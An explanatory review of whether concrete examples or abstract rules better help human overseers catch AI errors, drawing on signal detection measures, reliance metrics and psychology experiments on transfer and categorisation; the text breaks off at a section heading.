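# Do concrete examples or abstract rules better help human overseers catch model errors?

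## What counts as catching an error, and how it is measured

Human overseers check an AI system's outputs or behaviour and can reject, correct or report them. For example, a radiologist may reread a scan that software has marked up, or a programmer may review code from a language model. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself improve outcomes. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe users who approve one request after another from AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) until they stop looking closely at the requests.

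Examples and rules are two common formats for the help overseers need. An example is a concrete case, such as a similar past input with its outcome, or a sample failure. A rule is a general statement that covers many cases, such as an if-then condition, a guideline or a description of where the model fails. Much of the research also tests a third format that is useful for comparison, feature highlights, which are marks or scores showing which parts of an input most affected the model's output.

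*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's job into monitoring and intervening. To monitor well, overseers need the right information, and they must notice the parts that matter and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and an action that will work in the situation. Examples and rules mostly affect noticing and interpreting, and neither will help someone who has no power to stop the system. The central task in monitoring is error detection, which means rejecting or flagging an output that is in fact wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that oversight cannot be effective without error detection, and it counts unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones.

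### One weakness, described two ways

Suppose a railway company runs an assistant that answers passengers' questions, and an overseer reads each answer before it goes out. The company knows the assistant is reliable on timetables and seat reservations but unreliable on refunds, and it wants to warn the overseer.

For example, a passenger might ask whether a 40-minute delay entitles her to a refund. The assistant might answer that refunds start at 60 minutes, even though the company's terms set the limit at 30.

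A rule might be: if a question concerns refunds, check the answer against the company's terms, because the assistant often gets these wrong.

The example and the rule give an overseer different information. With only the example, the overseer must guess how general the error is. The assistant may be bad at refunds, at anything involving delays, or at numbers, or it may have had just this one limit wrong. With only the rule, the overseer knows the scope but not what a bad refund answer looks like, and flagging every refund answer would also flag the correct ones.

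Both formats depend on the errors following a pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors from random ones, and say that people can learn to recognise only the systematic ones. If all the errors were random, a person would do best to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than they are, and never otherwise. That seems right for someone who cannot look things up, but an overseer with the refund terms open could catch a random slip as well. The railway assistant's weakness is systematic, so an example or a rule can convey it.

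The company can show overseers the old refund case, or the rule, on the screen beside each new answer, or use it in onboarding, the training overseers get before they start work with a particular system. With on-screen help, the overseer doesn't have to remember anything, but the help takes time to read on every item. With training, the overseer must recall the refund case a week later and see that a question about a missed connection is the same sort of problem. Applying what one learned on one set of cases to new and different ones is called transfer. A result about on-screen help is therefore weak evidence about training, and vice versa.

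### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for flagging

Counting the errors that overseers catch is a poor way to score them, because anyone can catch every error by flagging everything. Signal detection theory addresses this by measuring both hits, which are wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and false alarms, which are correct outputs that the overseer flags. The hit rate is the fraction of wrong outputs flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of correct outputs flagged.

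The theory starts from the idea that each output leaves the overseer with an impression of how suspect it is. Wrong outputs look more suspect on average, but the two groups overlap. The overseer flags whatever passes some threshold. The hit rate can then rise for two quite different reasons. The overseer may have become better at telling the groups apart, which is a gain in sensitivity, or may have lowered the threshold, which is a change in response bias. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

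$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\frac{z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})}{2}$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. So $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.7)$ is about 0.524, $z(0.3)$ is about −0.524 and $z(0.1)$ is about −1.28. Sensitivity is $d'$, and a value of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones at all. Response bias is $c$. At 0 the threshold is neutral, a positive value means reluctance to flag, and a negative value means readiness to flag. (The sign depends on what a study treats as the "yes" response. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the acceptance of advice, so there a negative $c$ marks a tendency to accept.)

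Now take 100 of the railway assistant's answers, 20 of them wrong, and two overseers.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 20 wrong answers) | 14 | 10 |
| False alarms (of 80 right answers) | 24 | 8 |
| Hit rate | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| $d'$ | about 1.05 | about 1.28 |
| $c$ | 0 | about 0.64 |

A catches four more errors than B, but B is better at telling errors from correct output and misses errors mainly because of reluctance to flag. If B kept the same sensitivity and moved to a neutral threshold, the theory predicts about 15 hits and 21 false alarms, which is more hits and fewer false alarms than A. A could not beat B on both measures by changing its threshold. If A became strict enough to raise only 8 false alarms, A would catch about 8 errors, compared with B's 10.

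As things stand, the railway should prefer A only if a missed error is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, because A's four extra hits come with 16 extra false alarms. That could well be true of wrong refund advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and on the value of each kind of outcome. If there are 80 right answers to every 20 wrong ones, and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, an overseer should flag an answer only when the evidence is at least four times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right.

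Overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem. A judges 70 of the 100 answers correctly and B judges 82, but someone who accepts every answer would score 80 without catching any errors.

This matters when comparing examples with rules because a sample failure may simply make people warier. Wariness raises the hit rate, but telling people to be stricter could do the same. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, so training inspectors to see faults better would not fix the problem. Peh and colleagues remark that a test which scores only hits "rewards suspicion". Their remedy is to plant true but surprising statements among the errors, so that people who doubt everything lose marks.

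A score can also rise because people become readier to accept AI advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which written explanations of AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The score rose with no sign that people had become better at spotting errors. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People's threshold for deciding can also shift while their performance stays the same. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an AI that recommends an answer changes how much evidence people require before they decide, while "hypothesis-driven" support, which offers evidence about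 possible answers without recommending one, leaves that threshold about where it is without any AI.

$d'$ is independent of response bias only if the impressions left by wrong and right outputs both follow bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect. A hit rate of 0 or 1 also makes $z$ infinite. The most common remedy changes only the extreme rate, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of outputs used to calculate that rate. Another remedy, which Stanislaw and Todorov think may work better, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total number of wrong outputs and to the total number of right outputs. With only 100 answers, a gap of 0.23 in $d'$ could easily arise by chance, so A and B only illustrate the arithmetic. A real comparison would need many more outputs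 or many more overseers.

### What the person would have answered alone

Many experiments on AI advice use a different pair of measures, and these need one more piece of data. The person first answers without help, then sees the AI's answer, then answers again. Schemmer and colleagues built two ratios on this sequence. Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the advice is wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases: person right at first, AI wrong, person stays right}}{\text{cases: person right at first, AI wrong}}$$

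Its counterpart for correct advice is relative AI reliance:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases: person wrong at first, AI right, person switches to the right answer}}{\text{cases: person wrong at first, AI right}}$$

Suppose the railway's overseer answers all 100 questions herself before she sees the assistant's answers. On the 20 that the assistant gets wrong, her first answer is right on 12, and she keeps it on 9 of those. Her relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 0.75. On the 80 that the assistant gets right, her first answer is wrong on 30, and she accepts the correction on 24 of those. Her relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.80.

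Without her first answers, nobody could separate the 12 questions she initially got right from the 8 she initially got wrong. If she ends up wrong on one of the 12, the assistant's advice led her to abandon a correct answer. If she ends up wrong on one of the 8, the advice may have changed nothing. Older scoring counts both as overreliance, the acceptance of a wrong AI output. Schemmer and colleagues instead drop every case in which the person and the AI agree at the start, because if she then keeps her answer, there is no way to tell whether she relied on herself or on the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) sets out all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, and the two approaches differ when all three are wrong.

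Neither ratio means much alone. Someone who never changes an answer has a relative self-reliance of 1 and a relative AI reliance of 0, and someone who always defers to the AI has the reverse. If a format raises relative self-reliance, it may have taught people to spot bad advice, or it may have made them more stubborn. We can only tell which by also looking at relative AI reliance.

Experiments now normally record a participant's first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which did so. Nine reported relative self-reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which doesn't separate catching the model's errors from accepting its correct answers.

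Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer changes the task, though. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI's decision more readily when they see it before forming their own, and an overseer at the railway would normally read the assistant's answer first. Experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore make people look more independent than they would be at work. Relative self-reliance also doesn't count it as a success when an overseer suspects a refund answer is wrong, doesn't know the right one, and passes it to a colleague. For long written outputs with no single correct answer, hits and false alarms are probably better measures, provided someone can determine which outputs were wrong.

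### Confidence and satisfaction

An example or a rule can also change how confident overseers feel, which needs its own measure. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. An overseer who reports 90% confidence in each of 50 verdicts should be right on 45 of them. If she is right on 35, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A person who guesses on every item and says so is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, so she is useless as a check. Raees and Papangelis found confidence ratings in 8 of their 22 studies, and they conclude that neither confidence nor trust shows whether people rely on an AI appropriately. People can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

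Satisfaction is an even less direct measure of error detection. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, December 2025) reports an experiment in which 189 people chose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should start drawing their Social Security pensions to collect the most money. Participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age after each attempt. One group of 63 got no explanations. A second group got "placebic" explanations, which sound like explanations but add no information, such as that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The third group got useful explanations, such as that this person will live long and should file later to get larger monthly payments. All participants then completed ten new scenarios without help.

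People who read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those who read empty explanations and 2.87 for those who read none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, but the difference between useful explanations and none was not. The group with useful explanations still earned larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups. Yet the two groups that read explanations gave equal ratings of their satisfaction with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

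That equivalence only just passed its statistical test (p = 0.048). Ratings of how much the explanations had helped showed neither a clear difference nor a clear match. Greater satisfaction with the practice session went with lower test error (a correlation of −0.39), while satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to it (−0.07). Some ratings are therefore somewhat informative about performance, but asking people whether they liked the explanations seems to be among the least useful ways to measure it.

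Shymanski and colleagues measured whether people had learned to do a task themselves. Someone who has learned the task may still accept a wrong answer from an AI system, but the agent in this experiment never gave a wrong answer, so participants had no errors to catch. The experiment also does not compare examples with rules, because its useful explanations were in effect short rules attached to a case whose answer the participant had just seen.

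## Learning experiments that compare examples, rules and both together

Some of the most direct comparisons of rules with examples come from studies that taught statistical reasoning. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught the law of large numbers, which holds that larger random samples tend to reflect the population better. They randomly assigned 347 adults and high school students in suburban New Jersey to five kinds of preparation.

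The rule group read four pages about sampling and then watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn that was 70% blue and 30% red, in samples of one, four and 25. The examples group read a one-sentence version of the law and three problems with answers that applied it. Another group got the rule training and then the three problems. A reminder group got only the one-sentence version and a brief illustration, to test whether mentioning the law worked as well as teaching it. The control group got no training.

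Everyone then wrote answers to 18 problems about everyday life, and the law applied to 15 of them. In one problem, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A good answer points out that Keith has seen far fewer plays than the old man. A coder who didn't know which training each person had received judged whether each answer used a statistical idea and, if so, whether it used the idea well.

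| Preparation | People | Answers using a statistical idea | Share of those that were good | Good answers as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| Reminder only | 73 | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Rule | 69 | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Examples | 69 | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule and examples | 68 | 64% | 71% | 46% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Rules and examples helped about equally, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. People who got both used statistical ideas more often than people who got either alone, and their gain over untrained people, 22 percentage points, was close to the sum of the two separate gains. But they also got more training, and no group got twice as many rules or twice as many examples, so the extra gain may come from the amount of training rather than the combination.

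The rule and examples groups also differed less than their names suggest. The rule group saw a concrete demonstration with gumballs. The examples group read the law before any examples, and every sample answer explained how the law applied. The experiment therefore compared two ways to teach the same rule, and did not test what people would have learned from examples without the rule or an explanation.

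### Did training improve judgement or only readiness?

Someone who has just learned about sample size might start calling every sample too small, and Fong and colleagues planned for this. In one problem, a brewery foreman runs 300 cases of new bottles through his filling machine and sees hardly any jams, but his mechanics have just serviced the machine. His sample is large but biased, so an answer that calls it too small is a false alarm.

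False alarms were possible on seven problems. People made almost none on three of them, and on a fourth the false-alarm rate was about 10% and similar across the groups. On the other three, the rate was about 16% for trained people and 10% for untrained people.

We can roughly apply the measures of sensitivity and response bias here. Untrained people used a statistical idea on about 43% of the problems that called for one. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, that gives a $d'$ of about 1.1. A person with the same sensitivity who loosened their threshold until false alarms reached 16% would use the idea on about 55% of such problems, and the trained groups averaged 58%. On the three worst problems, greater readiness to mention sample size could therefore explain most of the gain. This calculation is the least favorable to training, because the other four problems showed little sign of extra false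 alarms. Training also improved the quality of the statistical answers, which greater readiness alone would not do.

The answers to another problem are more useful for oversight than the headline result. In it, a tax auditor checks 4,000 returns and finds that errors favour taxpayers and the government about equally, but her boss objects on a hunch. People who had studied examples were less likely to dismiss her sample as too small than people who had only learned the rule. Fong and colleagues think this is because one of the three examples had the same structure, while the rule training never covered how large a sample needs to be. This is only one problem, but it suggests that an example can show people where a rule stops applying. At the railway, an overseer who has only read that refund answers are often wrong might learn the limits of that rule from a refund question that was answered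 correctly.

The training carried over well to new subjects. All three examples came from what the experimenters called objective matters, such as sports results and academic achievement, yet people improved just as much on lotteries and on personal judgements, such as which college someone would like. In a second experiment, 166 undergraduates either got no training or learned the rule along with examples from one of the three areas. Untrained students gave statistical answers 53% of the time. Trained students did so 72% to 81% of the time, and they had no advantage in the area their examples came from. Fong and colleagues warn against expecting this in general. Their areas were very broad, and the test came right after the training.

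### Having the knowledge and thinking to use it

Trained participants had another advantage that overseers usually lack, because their instructions mentioned that the law might help with many of the problems. A similar note didn't help people who had read only the one-sentence version, but trained people knew from it which knowledge to apply.

To see what happens without the note, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last. They told the men they were surveying students' opinions on sports. One question asked why baseball's best newcomers tend to do worse in their second year. A statistical explanation is that an exceptional first year is partly luck. Statistical explanations rose from 16% to 37% over the term, and from 50% to 70% on a similar question about batting averages. Two other questions showed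 no improvement, including one that asked the students to criticise a study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance. So a taught principle can come to mind unprompted, but it doesn't do so reliably.

Another line of research focuses on this gap, using a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. At most about 10% of people find this solution without help.

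*Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) describes how Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak used the tumour problem in 1983. People first read stories with the same structure, supposedly to test their comprehension. In one, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of men down several converging roads. In another, a fire chief has a circle of people throw buckets of water on a blaze at the same time. Readers then tried the tumour problem, first without and then with a hint to use the stories.

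People given two stories solved the problem more often than people given one, both before the hint and overall. People who stated the shared idea when describing how the stories were alike were also more likely to solve the problem. Stating the principle alongside a single story did little, and people still rarely used it without the hint. On this evidence, a second example seems to help more than adding a rule to the first.

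Catrambone and Holyoak then tested whether the second story was enough by itself or whether people had to compare the two. In their first experiment, 77 students tried the tumour problem immediately after reading. In their second, 97 students tried it after 30 minutes or a week, with an unrelated questionnaire in between.

| Stories and task | Time before the problem | Solved before the hint | Solved in total |
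|---|---|---|---|
| Two related stories, compared | None | 47% | 68% |
| Two related stories, not compared | None | 16% | 74% |
| One related and one unrelated, compared | None | 16% | 53% |
| One related and one unrelated, not compared | None | 25% | 30% |
| Two related stories, compared | 30 minutes | 11% | 71% |
| Two related stories, not compared | 30 minutes | 10% | 58% |
| Two related stories, compared | One week | 7% | 47% |
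| Two related stories, not compared | One week | 6% | 38% |

Among people who read two stories without comparing them, only 16% used the stories' solution on the problem unprompted, and a one-sentence hint brought the total to 74%. Comparing the stories closed much of that gap when people got the problem immediately. When they got it half an hour later, after a questionnaire, people who had compared the stories did no better before the hint than people who had never read them. Many could still solve the problem once someone told them to use what they had read. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, describe the same pattern across many studies: people generally apply an earlier case well once they have it in mind, but often fail to recall it in a new context.

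An overseer who studied the 40-minute refund case during onboarding a week ago is like the students who came back after seven days, and nobody tells her which of today's answers the case applies to. On-screen help serves as the hint if it shows the right case.

Examples may help more at the railway than these experiments suggest, however, because the experiments used stories about armies, fires and tumours, which have no surface features in common. Catrambone and Holyoak note that people do recall a case unprompted after several days if it shares at least one striking surface feature with the new problem. The word "refund" is such a feature, so a sample failure involving a refund should help more with the next refund question than with a question about a missed connection that the model gets wrong for the same underlying reason.

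Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got more unprompted solutions after a week and a change of setting by using three stories instead of two, asking detailed questions that steered readers towards what the stories shared, and slightly rewording the tumour problem to bring out the common structure. A training designer could use more stories and detailed questions, but the rewording is harder to copy because no one edits an AI system's errors to resemble the training material.

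Varying the examples had no visible effect on transfer in the experiment with delays, where students read two military stories, two fire-fighting stories or one of each. But almost nobody solved the problem before the hint, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit from variety without the hint.

### A stated rule against bare examples

Fong and colleagues gave both groups the rule in some form, but Clement (1987), in *Applying General Principles to Novel Problems as a Function of Learning History*, gave it to only one group. Forty-five undergraduates studied written statements of two general strategies, paraphrased them from memory and checked their paraphrases. One strategy, which solves the tumour problem, was to send weak forces along many paths at once when a strong force can't travel along a single path to the target. Another 40 read two or three stories for each strategy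 and had to work out the strategy themselves and write it down.

Everyone then attempted a set of problems three times. The set included one problem for each strategy. The first time, nobody told participants that the strategies were relevant. The second time, they knew that each strategy fitted one of the problems and had to work out which one. The third time, Clement told them which strategy fitted which problem.

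The people who had studied the written rule did better on every pass. The gap was largest when people had to think of the strategy or choose between strategies, though on the third pass the story readers caught up on one of the two strategies. The gap remained even among people who could describe the strategies accurately from memory. Clement suggests that these story readers still associated the rule with generals and fire chiefs, so a problem about a hospital didn't remind them of it. Irrelevant details from the stories also seem to have led some people to apply one of the strategies wrongly. A similar concern underlies the dispute over abstract and concrete materials in mathematics teaching.

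In a second experiment, 23 more undergraduates read the written rule first and then picked out the parts of each story that illustrated it. They did better than people given only the stories, but not significantly better than people given only the rule. This is weak evidence against combining the two, because the groups were small and Clement compared these students with some of the participants from her earlier experiment instead of randomly assigning everyone in a new one.

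Clement's finding seems to conflict with Gick and Holyoak's, as she notes, and with the tie between examples and rules that Fong and colleagues found. The tie is fairly easy to explain. In the statistics experiment, each example came with an analysis that named the rule and applied it, whereas people in Clement's experiment had to find the rule on their own. Examples probably work as well as a rule when someone has already extracted the rule from them, and less well when learners have to extract it themselves. The conflict with Gick and Holyoak is harder to resolve, because people in their studies did use what they had drawn from stories, at least when they were tested immediately.

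A rule given without examples can also fail. Chen, Yanowitz and Daehler (1995), in *Constraints on Accessing Abstract Source Information*, note that an abstract principle alone often doesn't help with later problem solving, and they report that concrete instances of the principle helped children use it. Clement's participants, by contrast, were undergraduates who had practised putting the rule into their own words. A new overseer who has only skimmed a line of guidance may be more like the children, and may also need examples to apply it.

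### Worked examples in the classroom

The largest body of evidence for examples comes from schools, where the usual alternative to studying them is practice. A worked example is a problem shown with its full solution. Beginners tend to learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems themselves, which psychologists call the worked example effect.

The standard account is that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few items. A pupil who faces 3x + 5 = 20 without a method compares what he has with what he wants, tries a step that seems to narrow the difference, and compares again. He may reach the answer this way, but keeping track of the search uses up the capacity he would need to notice the general pattern, which is to undo the addition and then the multiplication. A worked solution removes the search, so he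 can attend to the pattern.

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combines 181 measured effects from 55 studies, ranging from elementary school to university. The average effect was g = 0.48, or about half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical student who studied worked examples would outscore about 68% of the students who didn't. The effect was medium-sized both when students used the examples to learn a new skill and when they used them to practise it.

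The effect shows that a beginner who has been introduced to a rule often gains more from seeing it applied than from struggling to apply it. It doesn't show that examples work better than rules. Pupils in the comparison groups typically solved problems rather than studying rules, and in many of these experiments both groups had learned the relevant principle before the examples began.

Adding an explanation to each worked example is the nearest classroom equivalent to showing a rule beside a case. Across 21 experiments, this had minimal benefit on average. Explanations improved understanding of concepts more than skill in carrying out a procedure, and they weren't necessarily better than other ways of getting learners to think about an example, such as having them explain it to themselves. The statistics experiment, by contrast, found gains from combined training. One possible reason for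 the difference is that a learner who already knows the principle gets little from reading it again at every step.

The evidence on self-explanation is inconsistent. Learners who actively explain worked examples to themselves usually do better on new kinds of problems, but Barbieri and colleagues found smaller effects in lessons that included prompts to explain than in lessons without them. Answering a prompt takes time and attention, and a pupil who doesn't understand the solution may write down a wrong explanation. Comparisons between studies are also less reliable than random assignment, since the lessons with prompts may have differed from the others in many ways. The students who compared the general with the fire chief were also answering a kind of prompt, and it nearly tripled the solutions they found without a hint. Prompts may do little for ordinary test scores while helping people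 recognise an old idea in a new setting, but the two bodies of research differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

Help that suits beginners can also become useless or even harmful as people gain experience. This is called the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is again that working memory is limited, and people who already have a method use some of it reconciling the worked solution with what they know, without learning anything. Most of the learners in this research were pupils and students. A radiologist with twenty years' practice may be new to a particular piece of software but not to scans, so examples of the software's failures might still teach her something, while step-by-step instruction in reading scans probably would not.

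### Lessons built on wrong solutions

In some mathematics lessons, pupils find or explain a mistake in a solution they are shown. A pupil might see 2(x + 3) = 14 rewritten as 2x + 3 = 14 and have to say what went wrong. Of all the classroom designs, this is the most similar to showing an overseer an example of a model error.

Barbieri and colleagues found larger effects in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that used incorrect examples, alone or alongside correct ones. This is evidence against using faulty solutions to teach mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about how to teach people to catch mistakes, because the meta-analysis pooled performance in mathematics. A pupil might become quicker to notice a badly expanded bracket but no better at solving equations, and that lesson would look like a failure in an average of mathematics scores. Incorrect examples could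 therefore still be better for teaching people to spot errors, but the pooled result cannot show whether they are.

A suitable test would give pupils unfamiliar solutions, some right and some wrong, and count both hits and false alarms, because pupils who spend a term looking at mistakes could easily come to expect one in every answer.

### Doing a task and checking someone else's work

In schoolwork, learners have to produce an answer, while overseers have to judge one that already exists. The statistics experiment falls between the two, because in many of its problems participants had to judge someone else's reasoning, such as Keith's about the slot machines, the foreman's about his bottles, or that of a basketball scout who decides from one bad finish that a player cracks under pressure. Training with a rule, with examples or with both improved answers across the set of problems. This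 gives some reason to think that learning a principle helps people criticise answers as well as solve problems.

The participants had an easier task than an overseer does, though. They were invited to comment on the reasoning in each problem, the training had taught them the principle they needed, and the law of large numbers applied to five of every six problems. They also had no answer from a system with a good record that they could just accept. In the railway's case, 80 of every 100 answers are right, so most of what the overseer reads needs no correction.

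The overseer also needs to know both the refund terms and which mistakes the assistant tends to make. Learning experiments teach only the equivalent of the refund terms. If she has mastered the terms, she can recognise a wrong time limit when she checks it, but she may still not know that refund answers are the ones to check.

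## Learning experiments in which examples mislead

The railway could direct the overseer's attention to refund answers by showing her the 40-minute case. Whether that works depends on what she learns from it, and in several well-known experiments people learned the wrong thing from an example.

### An example that contradicts the instructions

In 1986, Jo-Anne LeFevre and Peter Dixon gave people written instructions for solving inductive reasoning problems, which involve working out a pattern from a few items. The instructions came with an example that contradicted them. Across six experiments, most people consistently followed the example and ignored the instructions, according to Reed and Bolstad's *Use of Examples and Procedures in Problem Solving* (1991).

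Following the example may have been reasonable, because when a rule and an example in a manual conflict, the example may well be the better guide to what the writer wanted. But an outdated example can also lead people to ignore a correct rule. If the railway cut its refund limit from 30 minutes to 20 and updated the written rule but left the old example beside it, many overseers would probably keep using 30.

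### New cases that look like old ones

Allen and Brooks (1991) asked whether earlier cases still affect people who have a rule that always gives the right answer. Participants sorted drawings of imaginary animals into Builders and Diggers. Under one version of the rule, an animal was a Builder if it had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Every other animal was a Digger.

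People practised on eight drawings and then sorted eight new ones, each identical to a practice drawing except for its spots. In some cases, this difference changed the category. For example, a practice animal with six legs, a round body and spots is a Builder, but the same animal without spots is a Digger, even though it looks like a Builder. In other cases, the category stayed the same. The rule worked equally well on both kinds of new drawing, but people were slower or less accurate on the misleading ones, whose category had changed.

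Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, suspected that the misleading twins were simply harder to classify. The rule mentioned spots last, so someone who checked the features in order could classify a helpful twin after two checks but needed all three for a misleading one. Some helpful twins also had all three features of their category, which made them especially easy. When Thibaut and Gelaes controlled for both problems, 24 students misclassified 10% of the misleading twins and 6% of the helpful ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

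They then made the twins more alike by changing the outline of the body instead of the spots. This time 20 students got 45% of the misleading twins wrong and 3% of the helpful ones, even though they had the rule in front of them on a sheet of paper throughout.

A larger experiment with 190 students varied the amount of practice. Thibaut, Gelaes and Murphy (2018) describe it in *Does practice in category learning increase rule use or exemplar use—or both?*

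| Practice | Errors on close twins: misleading / helpful | Errors on less similar twins: misleading / helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 8 drawings, 5 times each | 47% / 3% | 18% / 2% |
| 8 drawings, 30 times each | 60% / 8% | 30% / 1% |
| 20 drawings, 2 times each | 25% / 3% | 9% / 5% |
| 20 drawings, 12 times each | 42% / 6% | 15% / 6% |

More practice on the same eight drawings made people worse at the misleading twins, although it was also more practice with the rule. Variety seems to have helped. Forty practice trials led to about half as many errors on close misleading twins when they covered 20 drawings instead of eight. (Thibaut and colleagues write that errors on misleading twins never passed 50%, but their own table gives the 60% shown here.)

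Even the 68 students who classified every misleading twin correctly took longer on them than on the helpful twins, about 1.7 seconds compared with 1.4.

Suppose the railway's overseer has closely studied the 40-minute refund failure. Another passenger asks about a 40-minute delay, and the assistant correctly answers that refunds start at 30 minutes. She may flag this answer because it looks like the old failure. She may likewise miss a wrong answer because it resembles one she has often approved. Sample failures could therefore lead to more false alarms and more misses, even if she also has an accurate rule.

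The effect may be weaker for text. Allen and Brooks didn't find it when they replaced the drawings with written lists of features. Thibaut and Gelaes think this is because printed words all look much the same, whereas each drawing had its own version of a leg or a spot. They did find the effect with drawings cut up into separate parts, so it doesn't depend on seeing a whole familiar animal. In *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, Brooks and Hannah likewise found that familiar-looking features influenced people more than new-looking ones that fitted the rule equally well. A radiologist who compares scans is probably more prone to the effect than someone who reads answers about train tickets.

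### Choosing a method by the story

With text, the more likely problem is that familiar subject matter misleads people. Novices often reuse the solution to an earlier problem that the current one reminds them of, as the psychologist Brian Ross describes in *Remindings in learning and instruction*. In experiments he published in 1984, Ross showed that subject matter often prompts the reminder. He taught people two ways to make the same kind of change in a computer text editor, each with a different sort of text. When they later edited a new text, they tended to use the method they had learned on similar text.

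Either method worked there, so the habit did no harm. Ross then taught principles of probability, each with an example that had its own story. Compared with test problems that had unfamiliar stories, people did better when the story matched the example for the right principle and worse when it matched the example for a different principle.

Surface similarity, which the stories in the tumour experiments lacked, helps people remember a case but doesn't ensure that the case applies. It is a good guide only when problems that look alike also tend to have the same solution. That is often true in practice, which is presumably why people rely on surface similarity. For the railway, its usefulness depends on whether the assistant's errors cluster by topic. If the assistant gets time limits wrong wherever they occur, an overseer who relies on the word "refund" will find only some of the errors.

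### How quickly an example stops helping

Reed and Bolstad measured how the value of an example falls as new problems move away from it. They gave 65 algebra students problems about two people sharing a job. In a typical one, Ann can type a manuscript in 10 hours and Florence in 5, and the student has to work out how long they need together. All the problems fit one equation:

$$\text{rate}_1 \times \text{time}_1 + \text{rate}_2 \times \text{time}_2 = \text{tasks}$$

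One group studied a solved example, one studied written procedures for filling in each part of the equation, and one studied both. All three groups could look back at this material while solving the test problems, which either matched the example or differed from it in one, two or three ways. For instance, one person might work longer than the other, or part of the job might already be complete.

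Overall, students got 34% of the equations right with the example, 15% with the procedures and 42% with both. The example's lead over the procedures was largest on the problem that matched it. When a problem differed from the example in one way, scores averaged 36% with the example and 19% with the procedures. When it differed in two ways, those scores were nearly equal, at 18% and 17%, while students with both got 30%. The differences among the three groups were statistically significant only on the matching problem, though students with both also did reliably better than those with procedures alone when there was one change.

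Reed and Bolstad explain the pattern with a simple model. A correct equation needs five correct values, and a student can get each one by copying the example, following a procedure or using general knowledge. The chance of a correct equation is

$$P = m^x r^y g^z$$

where $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the numbers of values that come from each source. The best fit to the results put $m$, the chance of copying a value correctly, at 0.96. For a procedure, $r$ was 0.65, and for general knowledge $g$ was 0.45. A student who copies all five values then succeeds about 82% of the time ($0.96^5$), but one who has to follow five procedures succeeds only about 12% of the time ($0.65^5$).

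The model reproduces the group results well, accounting for 94% of the variance, but it overstates how often students got individual values right. Its main lesson is probably still sound. A rule with several steps gives people several chances to make a mistake, even when every step is correct. The railway's rule about checking refund answers has one step, so it should leave less room for such mistakes.

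In a second experiment, some students got two examples, one simple and one complex, that together covered the range of test problems. On problems that differed from the simple example in two ways, these students averaged 62%, compared with 38% for students given the simple example and the procedures, and 24% for students given the simple example alone. Adding the complex example raised scores on these problems more than adding the procedures did.

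### Cups or symbols

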